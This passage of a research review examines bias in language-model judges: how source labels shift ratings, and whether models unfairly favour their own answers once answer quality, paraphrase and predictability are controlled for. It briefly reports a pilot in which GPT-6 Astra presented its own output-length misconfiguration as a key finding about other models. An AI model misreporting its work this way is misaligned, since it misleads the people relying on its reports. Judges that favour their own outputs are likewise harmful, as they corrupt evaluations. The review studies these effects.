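In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), Haverals and Martin compared models with people on the same task. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Thirteen models and 556 people then chose which version better fitted the intended style. The models picked GPT-4's version 49% of the time without author labels, 30% with true labels and 64% with the labels swapped.

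Swapping labels allows the same calculation as swapping the order of two options. In log-odds, the labelled results are about −0.86 and 0.58. Their average, −0.14, is the gap between the texts, and half the difference between the two results, 0.72, is the advantage of a human label over an AI one. Between two equally good passages, the one labelled as human would win about 67% of the time. For people, the same calculation gives 57%. The headline figure of 34 points is larger because it compares a label that counts against GPT-4's text with one that counts in its favour. Haverals and Martin found a similar effect with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the result.

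Source labels can bias people more than models, as *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found for judgments of logical fallacies. Labels may have less influence on this task because whether an argument is fallacious is a more definite question than whether a passage sounds like Cockney.

The label can also lead a judge to answer a different question from the one the researcher intended. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model rated every statement once with no source and once with each of nine sources, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Attributing the statements to "a person" or to a language model changed average agreement by less than one point out of 100. But attributing them to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's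 agreement by 6 points overall and by 24 on international politics. On those topics, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by 3, while Mistral's drop of 5 wasn't statistically significant.

DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American. Models' explanations don't reliably identify what caused their scores, but DeepSeek's fits this pattern well. The models seem to have rated how well the opinion suited its author. Germani and Spitale therefore describe the effect as a shortcut, not hostility towards Chinese people.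 The effect also depends on the topic, since DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to a Chinese person.

### When the source is evidence

Popov's judges saw the whole text and only had to assess the writing, so the author's name should have made no difference. But when a shopper's assistant sees two short listings, the shop can be evidence about things the listings leave out.

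In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), Khan, Amani and colleagues gave twelve models pairs of items with the same content but different sources. The models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was medicine, but only 19% when it was computer vision. That is a sensible use of a label, because a medical journal's reviewers are better judges of medical papers. Other results are harder to defend, such as some models responding differently to an outlet's age than to its founding year, although the two give the same information. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether source preferences are desirable in general.

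*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested what models might be inferring from a search result's source. The study paired results that met the same requirements, one from a site the model tended to prefer and one from a site it tended to avoid, then swapped the displayed sources. Showing the preferred source raised an item's share of choices by 2.5 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of item. Some product listings had no price, even though the shopper had asked for one in a certain range. When Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both listings, the preferred site's share fell from 88% to 59% for Tulu 3 8B, but only from 96% to 94% for Qwen3.5 27B. Tulu seems to have used the site mostly as a clue to the price. Qwen may have used it as a clue to something else, such as delivery or returns, or may just have favoured the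 site.

They also showed how a model could acquire such a habit. They trained three small models on choices between two invented shops, one of which had the better product 80% of the time. When two products met the request equally well, the trained models picked that shop 70% to 75% of the time. Relying on a shop's record is reasonable when the products are hard to compare, but less so when the listings show that both meet every requirement.

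To show that a judge gives a source too much weight, a researcher needs to know how much weight it deserves. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked eleven models to estimate salaries, changing only the job title from an ordinary one to a matched AI-related one. The estimates rose by 10.2%, but the real salaries in the matched pairs differed by 2.7%, so only part of the increase was justified. The studies of human and AI labels have no benchmark like the real salary difference. For health advice, it would be the difference in accuracy between human and AI answers that look equally good to the reader.

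### What a null label effect leaves open

Often nobody tells a judge who wrote the text. A judge that ignores labels could still favour its own family's writing, because it recognises the style or simply likes it. Popov's second study measured both effects on the same texts:

| Judge | Premium for its own family's text, neutral filename | Effect of its own family's name against rivals', on its own family's text |
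| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

The first column, like Žatuchin's own-model premium, adjusts for general differences between judges and between writers. GPT's figure in that column is about 19 times its figure in the second, so a study that only changed filenames would have found almost nothing. The premium doesn't prove that GPT recognised the writing or that the higher scores were undeserved. Showing that they were undeserved would require texts of known quality.

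A model can favour one author's label and another author's text. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 150 health questions with answers by human professionals and by GPT-4o, and labelled each answer as human-authored in one condition and AI-generated in another. Eight models trusted the same answer more when it was labelled as human-authored, but under either label they trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals'. A researcher who varied only the labels would conclude that models favour humans, while one who compared only unlabelled answers would conclude that they favour AI.

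Recognition could also make a label effect look smaller. A judge that can tell from the prose that a person wrote an essay may not believe a filename that credits Claude, so a weak response to the label could be a sign of strong recognition. Testing for this requires disguising the prose, for example by rewording it. Hiding the author's name, as Popov suggests, would remove the effect in the table's second column but leave the first column unchanged.

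## Self-preference compared with known answer quality

A judge that writes better answers than its rivals should usually prefer its own. Suppose one model solves 90% of a set of maths problems, another solves 60%, and their failures are independent. Exactly one of them is right on 42% of the problems, and in 86% of those cases it is the stronger model. If the stronger model judged those pairs and always recognised the correct solution, it would choose its own 86% of the time. A judge shows *self-preference* only when it favours its own output more than the output's quality warrants, so none of those choices would count. Žatuchin used other models' choices as a stand-in for quality when calculating the own-model premium, but it is better to know the quality directly.

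*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), the best-known early study, did not compare self-preference with known answer quality. It had models judge summaries of news articles and tested whether they could recognise their own. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries much better than the two weaker models did, and stronger recognition was associated with stronger self-preference. In one version, the judge scored each summary from 1 to 5. If GPT-4 gave its own summary 3.0 and Claude 2's summary of the same article 2.0, Claude's normalised score was 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.4. But a fair judge could also give Claude's summary 0.4 if GPT-4's summary was better.

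### Tasks with checkable answers

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested self-preference on tasks where a computer can check the answer: maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short Python programs (MBPP+). Eleven open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters compared their own answers with those of seven other models. To measure accuracy, Chen and colleagues used only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

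Models that did better on a task also judged answers to it more accurately, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks. They also voted for their own answers more often, but mostly when those answers were correct. When Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own answer on these MATH500 pairs, that answer was the correct one 97% of the time.

That 97% is only weakly reassuring, because a judge that always voted for itself would also get a high figure if its answer was usually correct. The pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong are more informative. In those pairs, Qwen2.5-72B still picked its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they tended to pick their own answer more often.

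Chen and colleagues call these mistaken votes harmful self-preference. But a strong model that fails a problem has probably made an error that is hard for it to spot. If it repeats the error while judging, it will reject the correct answer no matter who wrote the wrong one.

### Separating earned votes from unearned ones

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, set out to measure how much of the apparent bias comes from such errors. They split a judge's votes for itself into legitimate ones, where its answer really is better, and illegitimate ones, where it is worse. Three quantities describe the judge:

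- A is the share of pairs in which its own answer is better.
- L is how often it votes for its own answer in those pairs.
- I is how often it votes for its own answer in the remaining pairs, where it is worse.

The judge's overall rate of voting for itself is A × L + (1 − A) × I. A perfect judge would vote for itself at rate A, so subtracting A gives the bias:

bias = (1 − A) × I − A × (1 − L)

The first product is the share of all cases in which the judge picks its own answer when it is worse, and the second is the share in which it rejects its own answer when it is better. If A is 80%, L is 90% and I is 50%, the bias is 10 − 8, or 2 percentage points. The judge looks almost neutral, even though it picks its own answer in half the cases where that answer is worse. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on I.

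But a high I doesn't establish self-preference either. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad and picks at random has an I of 50%. If only 20% of its own answers are better, the formula gives it a bias of 30 points, even though its choices don't depend on who wrote the answers.

### Replacing one wrong answer with another

To correct for this, Roytburg and colleagues test how the same judge votes on another model's wrong answer. Suppose a judge fails a maths problem that a reference model solves, then votes for its own answer over the reference answer with a probability of 60%. The researchers replace the judge's answer with one from another model that failed the same problem, and keep the reference answer unchanged. If the judge votes for the substitute with a probability of 55%, only the remaining 5 percentage points can be self-preference.

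They show each pair in both orders and average the results. When several models failed the problem, they average the judge's votes over all the substitutes. They then average the differences over every problem the judge failed and use a paired t-test to check whether the average is larger than chance would explain.

One of the 54 combinations of judge and task is Qwen2.5-7B on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to chatbots. In the 2,261 pairs where the judge's own answer was the worse one, it voted for that answer 37.6% of the time. The correction subtracts the 32.7% of the time that it voted for the substitutes, which leaves 4.9 percentage points. The published table lists this difference beside the original voting rate, but it isn't a voting rate itself.

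The same calculation for six sizes of Qwen2.5 changes which judges look worst:

| Judge | Votes for its own inferior answer | Votes for substitutes | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

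The smallest model has the highest uncorrected rate, but it chose almost at random and voted for other models' inferior answers about as often as its own. The largest model rarely voted for an inferior answer, but it did so about twice as often when the answer was its own. The 7B row pools several reference models, while the other rows use only Llama 3.1 70B. Against that reference alone, the 7B model's difference is 3.3 points, which fits the same pattern.

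### How much of the earlier evidence survives

Of the 54 combinations, which reproduce four earlier studies, 28 still show statistically significant self-preference. The other 26 are not all unbiased. Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 9.4 points on MATH500, nearly twice its excess on AlpacaEval, but the result narrowly missed significance because there were only 29 cases.

Roytburg and colleagues also describe their 89.6% figure in two incompatible ways. In the abstract, they write that the results that remain significant cover 89.6% of "total self-preference probability mass", which suggests that most of the bias survives. In the introduction, they write that evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, so that most of it disappears.

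The results support the introduction. For Qwen2.5-7B on AlpacaEval, the drop from 37.6 to 4.9 is a reduction of 87%. The average reduction over the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries is 89.6%. This average includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when a judge favours the substitutes over its own answers. Capping those at 100% lowers the average to 85%. Judges in these 50 combinations voted for their own inferior answers 39% of the time on average and for the substitutes 34% of the time.

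So most of the votes that earlier studies counted as harmful self-preference would probably have gone to a wrong answer anyway. The excess averaged 5 points, but on MMLU it was 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Chen and colleagues found that judges made fewer harmful votes for themselves when they reasoned step by step before the verdict. With the substitutes as a baseline, the benefit is less consistent. Reasoning first reduced Llama 3.3 70B's excess on MMLU from 23 points to 10, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's on MATH500 from 9 to 19. The lowest rates in Chen and colleagues' study came from models trained to reason at length, which Roytburg and colleagues didn't include in their test of reasoning.

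### What the substitution assumes

Two answers that both lose to the same reference answer can differ in quality. One may have a small error in the last line while the other is nonsense, and a sensible judge would vote for the first more often.

This probably explains the strangest results, which come from repeating Panickssery and colleagues' summary experiments. On two collections of news articles, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 49% and 47% of the time, but for the substitutes 67% and 70% of the time. Although the substitutes had also lost, they may have been better than GPT-4's summaries, because they came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all considerably newer models. GPT-4 could also have been underrating its own summaries.

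Wrong answers can also differ in what they conclude. If a judge keeps making the same mistake, it will favour any answer that shares that mistake, including its own. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge's. Averaged over the three checkable tasks, Qwen2.5-32B's excess stayed at 12 points, Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 13 to 8, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 4 to 13. For these judges, a shared conclusion doesn't explain the preference, so the cause is more likely to be the working or the wording. Experiments that reword the answers can test this.

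The method also requires reliable judgments of which answer is better. For maths, a program can compare the final answers. For AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness, Roytburg and colleagues used a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Agreement between pairs of these models had a kappa of 0.60 to 0.68, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The panel's errors don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose the panel is wrong about 15% of pairs, the judge's answers really beat the reference half of the time, and the substitutes beat it only 20% of the time. Then 15% of the judge's answers that the panel rates inferior are better than the reference, compared with 4% of the substitutes rated inferior. A perfect judge would appear to favour itself by 11 points, about as much as Qwen2.5-32B did on AlpacaEval.

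The imbalance was probably smaller than this in most cases, because judges and their substitutes had similar overall win rates (a correlation of 0.85). But the strongest model in any pool can only have weaker models as substitutes. Evidence from checkable tasks is therefore more convincing in principle, but there is less of it because strong models fail so few of these problems. Qwen2.5-72B's excess of 20 points on MATH500 comes from 20 cases, in which it voted for its own wrong answer 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues had reported 86%. The two studies score ties and probabilities differently, which may explain part of the gap.

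Roytburg and colleagues give further evidence that uncertainty drives the votes. A judge's *entropy*, which measures how undecided its vote is, was similar for its own wrong answers and for the substitutes. However, entropy is the same for a 30% vote as for a 70% vote, so this comparison could miss a judge that reverses its vote when one of the answers is its own.

### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for equally good answers instead of studying a judge's failures. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the twenty, scored every answer out of 10, and Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning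 a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, with each pair shown in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often each model picked its own answer both times. As a baseline, they took pairs of other models' answers, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge picked the target both times.

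| Judge | Picks its own answer in both orders | Baseline | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74% | 43% | +31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 34% | +23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 11% | −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | −23 |

Eight of the twenty judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no difference. These results don't fit a general claim that models prefer their own writing.

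The differences may not measure self-preference. Subtracting the baseline can't remove a judge's general liking for a certain style or length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Each answer in a baseline pair takes a turn as the target, so the baseline is half the share of pairs that the judge decides the same way in both orders. It corrects for position bias, but it doesn't depend on which style the judge likes. If LongCat writes long, thorough answers and every judge likes such answers, LongCat will appear to favour itself.

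The baseline also limits how negative a result can be. DeepSeek-R1 decided only about a fifth of the baseline pairs consistently, so its difference couldn't have fallen below −11. Its −10 is close to that limit, while Claude's −23 is not close to Claude's own limit. Position decided nearly all of Llama 3.2 3B's choices, so its zero doesn't show that it judges fairly. Yang and colleagues guard against such cases by also testing whether each judge can pick the better answer when the two answers' scores are at least 2.5 points apart.

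A better correction would use other judges' opinions of the same answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give it. If the outside judges rank the answer 2.5 on average and the model ranks it 1.8, the bias is 0.7 ranks. Because everyone ranks the same text, an answer's quality does not by itself raise the measured bias. Yang and colleagues could make a similar comparison, since their baseline pairs already include other models' votes on LongCat's answers.

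The scores are also too noisy to guarantee that answers rated equal are equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Three human experts who grouped 1,000 answers by quality agreed with the automatic classification on 80% of pairs. Yang and colleagues had chosen difficult cases for this check, so 80% is respectable, but in some of the "equal" pairs, one answer must have been better than the other.

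### Changing the judge's activations

Several of Roytburg's co-authors had earlier tried to remove a model's self-preference using *steering vectors*, in *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to the activations to make a chosen kind of output more likely.

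Llama 3.1 8B judged its own summaries of news articles against GPT-3.5's, and three other models supplied the reference verdicts. Barzdukas and colleagues made one type of vector by subtracting the judge's average activations on biased votes from its average on unbiased ones. They made the other by adjusting a vector step by step until the judge picked GPT-3.5's summary in cases where it had wrongly picked its own. They built each type twice, once showing the judge which model wrote each summary and once hiding it. The table gives the share of votes that changed.

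| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Adjusted vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Adjusted vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Three of the four vectors reversed nearly all the unjustified votes, as the abstract reports. But they also reversed between 47% and 93% of the votes where the judge had rightly preferred its own summary. Suppose a judge votes for itself 100 times and 40 of those votes are unjustified. The averaged vector with authors hidden would reverse 39 of the unjustified votes, but also 52 of the 60 justified ones. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) would reverse 20 unjustified votes and 7 justified ones. The averaged vectors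 seem to have made the judge vote against itself rather than judge more accurately.

The unjustified votes may also have had nothing to do with authorship, because Barzdukas and colleagues didn't check whether the judge would have voted for an equally poor summary by another model. If it would have, they built the vectors partly from ordinary mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues later made this criticism of existing remedies in general. It also applies to Yang and colleagues' remedy, in which the judge chooses a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decides. This reduced their measure of self-preference by 31.5% on average, but that measure may include preferences that all the judges share.

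### Current models and better human work

Most of the judges in these studies are well behind today's best models, but even newer models don't always match people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. If one of these models chose its own report over a better one by a person, quality couldn't justify the choice. That still wouldn't prove self-preference, because the model might prefer any model's work to a person's, or fail to notice flaws that it would also miss in work by others.

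*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment, from an earlier round of Epoch's tests, that suggests how a model could miss such flaws. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models. If Astra didn't recognise the flaw while writing the report, it might not recognise it while judging one. Researchers could test this by asking Astra to choose between a report with this flaw and a better human one, first when Astra wrote the flawed report and then when another model did.

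## Paraphrase and style-transfer controls

A *paraphrase control* tests whether a judge such as Qwen2.5-32B favours its own answers because of their wording. The researcher rewords the answers without changing their meaning, then asks the judge again. If the preference disappears, it depended on the wording. In *style transfer*, the researcher rewrites the texts in a chosen style, such as a plain list of facts.

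The same test works for products. If a shopper's assistant prefers the lamp with the evocative listing, a researcher can turn both listings into specification sheets and check whether the assistant still prefers that lamp. The rewrite has to change enough of the wording and nothing else, but real rewrites tend to fall short on both requirements.

### Who rewords what

| What the researcher does | What this removes | What can still go wrong |
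| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewords one text | That text's particular word choices | Any damage from rewording falls on one side |
| Rewords both texts | Both texts' word choices, at a similar cost to each | Differences in tone, layout or length may survive |
| Rewrites both in one style | Most of the difference in style | Content still differs, and the new style may suit one text better |
| Has a third model do the rewriting | Any advantage from letting the judge or an author do it | The third model adds its own style and mistakes |

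A third model can do the rewriting in any of the other three versions.

Rewording only one text can make a loss of quality look like an effect of style. Suppose a judge picks its own answer over a rival's 82% of the time, which is log-odds of 1.5. Suppose also that rewording makes any text slightly clumsier and lowers its log-odds of being picked by 0.5. Rewording the judge's answer lowers its share to 73%, and rewording the rival's answer raises that share to 88%. Rewording both leaves it at 82%. A researcher who saw only the first result might conclude that the judge had preferred its own style, when the drop came only from the clumsiness that rewording adds to any text.

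### Both answers in one style

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, rewrote both answers. Their score is essentially the overall bias that Roytburg and colleagues later split into earned and unearned votes:

score = how often the judge picks its own answers − how often reference judges pick them

The reference judges were a panel of three models, including DeepSeek-V3, that Roytburg and colleagues also used. The panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on 100 pairs of answers.

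For the style test, Chen, Wang and colleagues took DeepSeek-V3 off the panel and had it rewrite both models' answers to AlpacaEval requests, once in an "attractive" style and once in a "humorous" style. The two Llama models in the table, which are base models without chat training, judged pairs of each other's answers, as did the two Qwen models.

| Judge | Common style | Score before | Score after |
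| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Humorous | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | Humorous | 2.0% | 1.2% |

All four scores fell, but none reached zero. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the content of the answers may explain what remained. Žatuchin, summarizing the wider literature, calls self-preference "largely style-carried" and says this experiment reduced it by a third to a half.

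That relies heavily on small changes. The smaller Qwen's score fell by 2.5 points, but the choice of panel affects scores by about as much. With DeepSeek-V3 still on the panel, the two Llama models had scored 21.6% and 0.4%, so removing it seems to have moved each score by 2.9 points. Each score also has a standard error of about 2.4 points if a judge and the panel disagree on 30% of 500 pairs. Only the drop for Llama 3.1 8B is clearly larger than this.

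Even that drop may not be a loss of self-preference, because this score, too, makes a judge that picks at random look biased whenever its own answers are worse. Qwen2.5 0.5B, which chose almost at random in Roytburg and colleagues' tests, scored 41.7% against Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Coin flips would give the same score if the panel picked Qwen's answers 8% of the time.

Llama 3.1 8B could be a milder case. Suppose it often guesses, and the panel picks its answers 31% of the time before the rewrite and 43% afterwards because DeepSeek-V3 has tidied up the weaker model's text. A judge that always guessed would pick its own answers half the time, so its score would fall from 19% to 7% even though it never had a preference. A falling score is evidence about style only if the panel's verdicts stay roughly the same.

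The evidence that the rewrites preserved the answers' meaning is also weak. Chen, Wang and colleagues plotted embeddings of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's answers before and after rewriting, and the two sets of points largely overlapped. This shows that the answers as a whole still covered the same topics, but a single answer could lose a caveat or gain a mistake without moving far on such a plot.

### Swapping two words

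Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, made a much smaller change. They suspected that judges favour their own answers partly because they recognise them, and so tried to disguise the author.

Mahbub and Feng took their questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on passages of about 4,200 words. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason. Mahbub and Feng kept the pairs of answers in which exactly one was right, showed each pair in both orders to a judge that had written one of the two answers, and dropped verdicts that changed with the order. They then had Llama 3.3 70B replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, leaving the other model's answer unchanged.

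The table shows the four judges that Mahbub and Feng added to their original five. It includes only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, except in the recognition figures, which cover all cases.

| Judge | Picked the rival's correct answer | After the swap | Identified its own answer | After the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
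| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Editing two words improved the four judges' results by 3 to 7 points, and the original five judges also improved. That is a large effect for such a light edit, but three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

Some of the gain may come from dropping inconsistent verdicts. Suppose that out of 100 consistent verdicts, Mistral gives 73 to itself and 27 to the rival. If the swap makes 20 of the 73 depend on the order of the answers, those 20 are no longer counted, and the rival's share rises to 27 out of 80, or 34%. Mistral's preference for itself would then be weaker, but it wouldn't have picked any more correct answers.

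Mahbub and Feng checked whether their edits had damaged only one of the two answers being compared. They had 30 people compare 500 answers with their edited versions, five people to each, and found no visible difference in quality. They also had the judges evaluate edited answers by other models. If the synonyms had simply made the answers worse, these verdicts should have changed as much as the judges' verdicts on their own answers, but they changed considerably less. Mahbub and Feng also tried swapping four words, adding spelling errors and using an existing tool for disguising authors. They recommend comparing such methods by the same standard, which is that a good disguise should change the author's own verdict much more than anyone else's.

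This is good evidence that the edit specifically changed how the judge evaluated its own text, but weaker evidence that recognition was responsible. Mistral improved the most even though it identified its own answers only 8% of the time, which left little recognition for the edit to remove. And in Roytburg and colleagues' substitution test on QuALITY, only one of the three judges favoured its own wrong answers.

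The swap can also make a judge's correct verdicts wrong. Across pairs with one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by up to 5.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's own answer was correct in 66% of its pairs, and it picked its own in 73%. It did overrate itself, but anything that pushed it away from its own answers could reverse more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

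For programming problems, a computer can check whether a rewritten program still produces the same output. Mahbub and Feng had another model restyle wrong programs that two Llama judges had written, and discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output on the test cases had changed. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of choosing GPT-4o's correct program over its own wrong one rose from 39% to 50%, while Llama 3.1 70B's stayed at 37%. The judges' recognition of their own programs didn't consistently change with their accuracy here either. When the rival was Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 70B recognised its own programs more often after the restyling (56%, up from 33%), but its accuracy didn't change.

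### The rival's answer in the judge's words

Even if small changes help, removing the difference in style altogether can increase a judge's bias towards its own answers. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. The judges then favoured their own wrong answers more than before and became better at identifying their own answers.

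Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the answers no longer differ in style, the judge picks the one it agrees with. This is plausible, but a judge that is merely repeating its mistake would favour anybody's argument for the same option.

A general penalty for altered text would also produce both results, as in the example of the judge that picked its own answer 82% of the time. The judge picked its own answer less often when synonyms were swapped into it, and more often when the rival's answer was paraphrased. The comparison with other models' verdicts makes this explanation unlikely for the synonyms, but Mahbub and Feng don't report such a comparison for the paraphrases. Paraphrasing is also more likely to damage the answer, because a judge that believes the correct answer is wrong is poorly suited to restating the argument for it.

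In another experiment they swapped the reasons, so the judge saw its own wrong option with the rival's reason, and the rival's correct option with a reason the judge had written. The three stronger models became more likely to pick the correct option. These models may have preferred their own prose, but a strong model may also write a more convincing argument for a correct answer than its rival did. Other judges' verdicts on the same swapped pairs would help separate these explanations.

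### Whether judges favour predictable text

A judge could favour its own wording without recognising it. Language models write by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, so a model usually finds its own text easy to predict. *Perplexity* measures how hard a text is to predict:

perplexity = exp( −average log-probability per token )

A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens.

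Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that this familiarity is the essence of self-preference. They took pairs of chatbot answers that people had voted on and grouped them by how much the two answers differed in perplexity. Most judges favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer, and several did so more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most judges were about as likely to pick another model's answer as their own.

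This analysis excluded GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias, because its perplexities were unavailable. The size of GPT-4's bias is also uncertain. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer, and Wataoka and colleagues took the difference, 0.52, as its self-preference. But people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. If people had voted for the worse answer in just 7% of all pairs, about half of their votes against GPT-4 would have been mistakes, and a perfect judge would also have scored 0.52.

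Later studies support a smaller role for predictability. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compared four families of open models in 9,312 judgments and never let a model judge its own answers. Judges picked their own family's answers 6.7 percentage points more often than judges from other families did. Those answers were also more predictable to them, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for answers from other families. Adding predictability to a regression reduced the family effect by 61%, from 0.30 to 0.12 in log-odds, or from about 7 percentage points to 3 for an otherwise even choice.

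Awuni and colleagues call this a description rather than a causal estimate. Their caution is justified because perplexity depends on content as well as style. If a judge model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, it will assign "Sydney" a high probability in an answer, so adjusting for perplexity also removes some of the effect of agreement about facts.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared outputs of similar predictability. They measured how often a judge passed an output that had failed a requirement, and divided the rate for its own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge, the ratio was 1.48 for programming problems, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for following instructions. Something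 other than predictability seems to contribute to the self-preference on programming, although a judge's own outputs may still be more predictable than the others within that quarter.

Whether judges identified the output as their own made more difference. On programming, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs they identified as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. This fits the recognition account, but judges may also be more likely to identify a program as their own if it looks correct to them.

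*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied a different bias and also found that predictability explained only part of it. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge still leaned more towards an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese.

Mahbub and Feng's results are also hard to explain by predictability alone. Swapping synonyms should make an answer less predictable to the model that wrote it, which fits their first result. But when a judge paraphrases its rival's answer, that answer should become more predictable to the judge and therefore more attractive, and the opposite happened.

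### When the preference survives

A preference that survives rewriting may be a response to content, or the rewrite may have kept enough of the original style to produce the same preference. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that identified with 97% accuracy which of five chatbots had written a text. The patterns it relied on persisted after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the texts. A classifier trained to identify the author may detect traces that have no effect on a judge, but researchers can't assume that a paraphrase has made the author unrecognisable.

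A result that survives rewriting is sometimes fairly convincing. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined why models grade real students' mathematics badly. To test whether untidy presentation was the cause, the researchers took 72 solutions that the judge had misgraded by at least two marks and rewrote each one in a standard format, keeping its logic. The judge was still badly wrong on 64 of them and gave exactly the right mark on two.

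Because the researchers selected cases in which the judge failed, a few would probably have improved after any rewording, whether or not style was the problem. So style probably doesn't account for all eight improvements. The judges seem to have had trouble with the students' reasoning itself, unless some of the untidiness remained in the standard format.

### When the preference disappears

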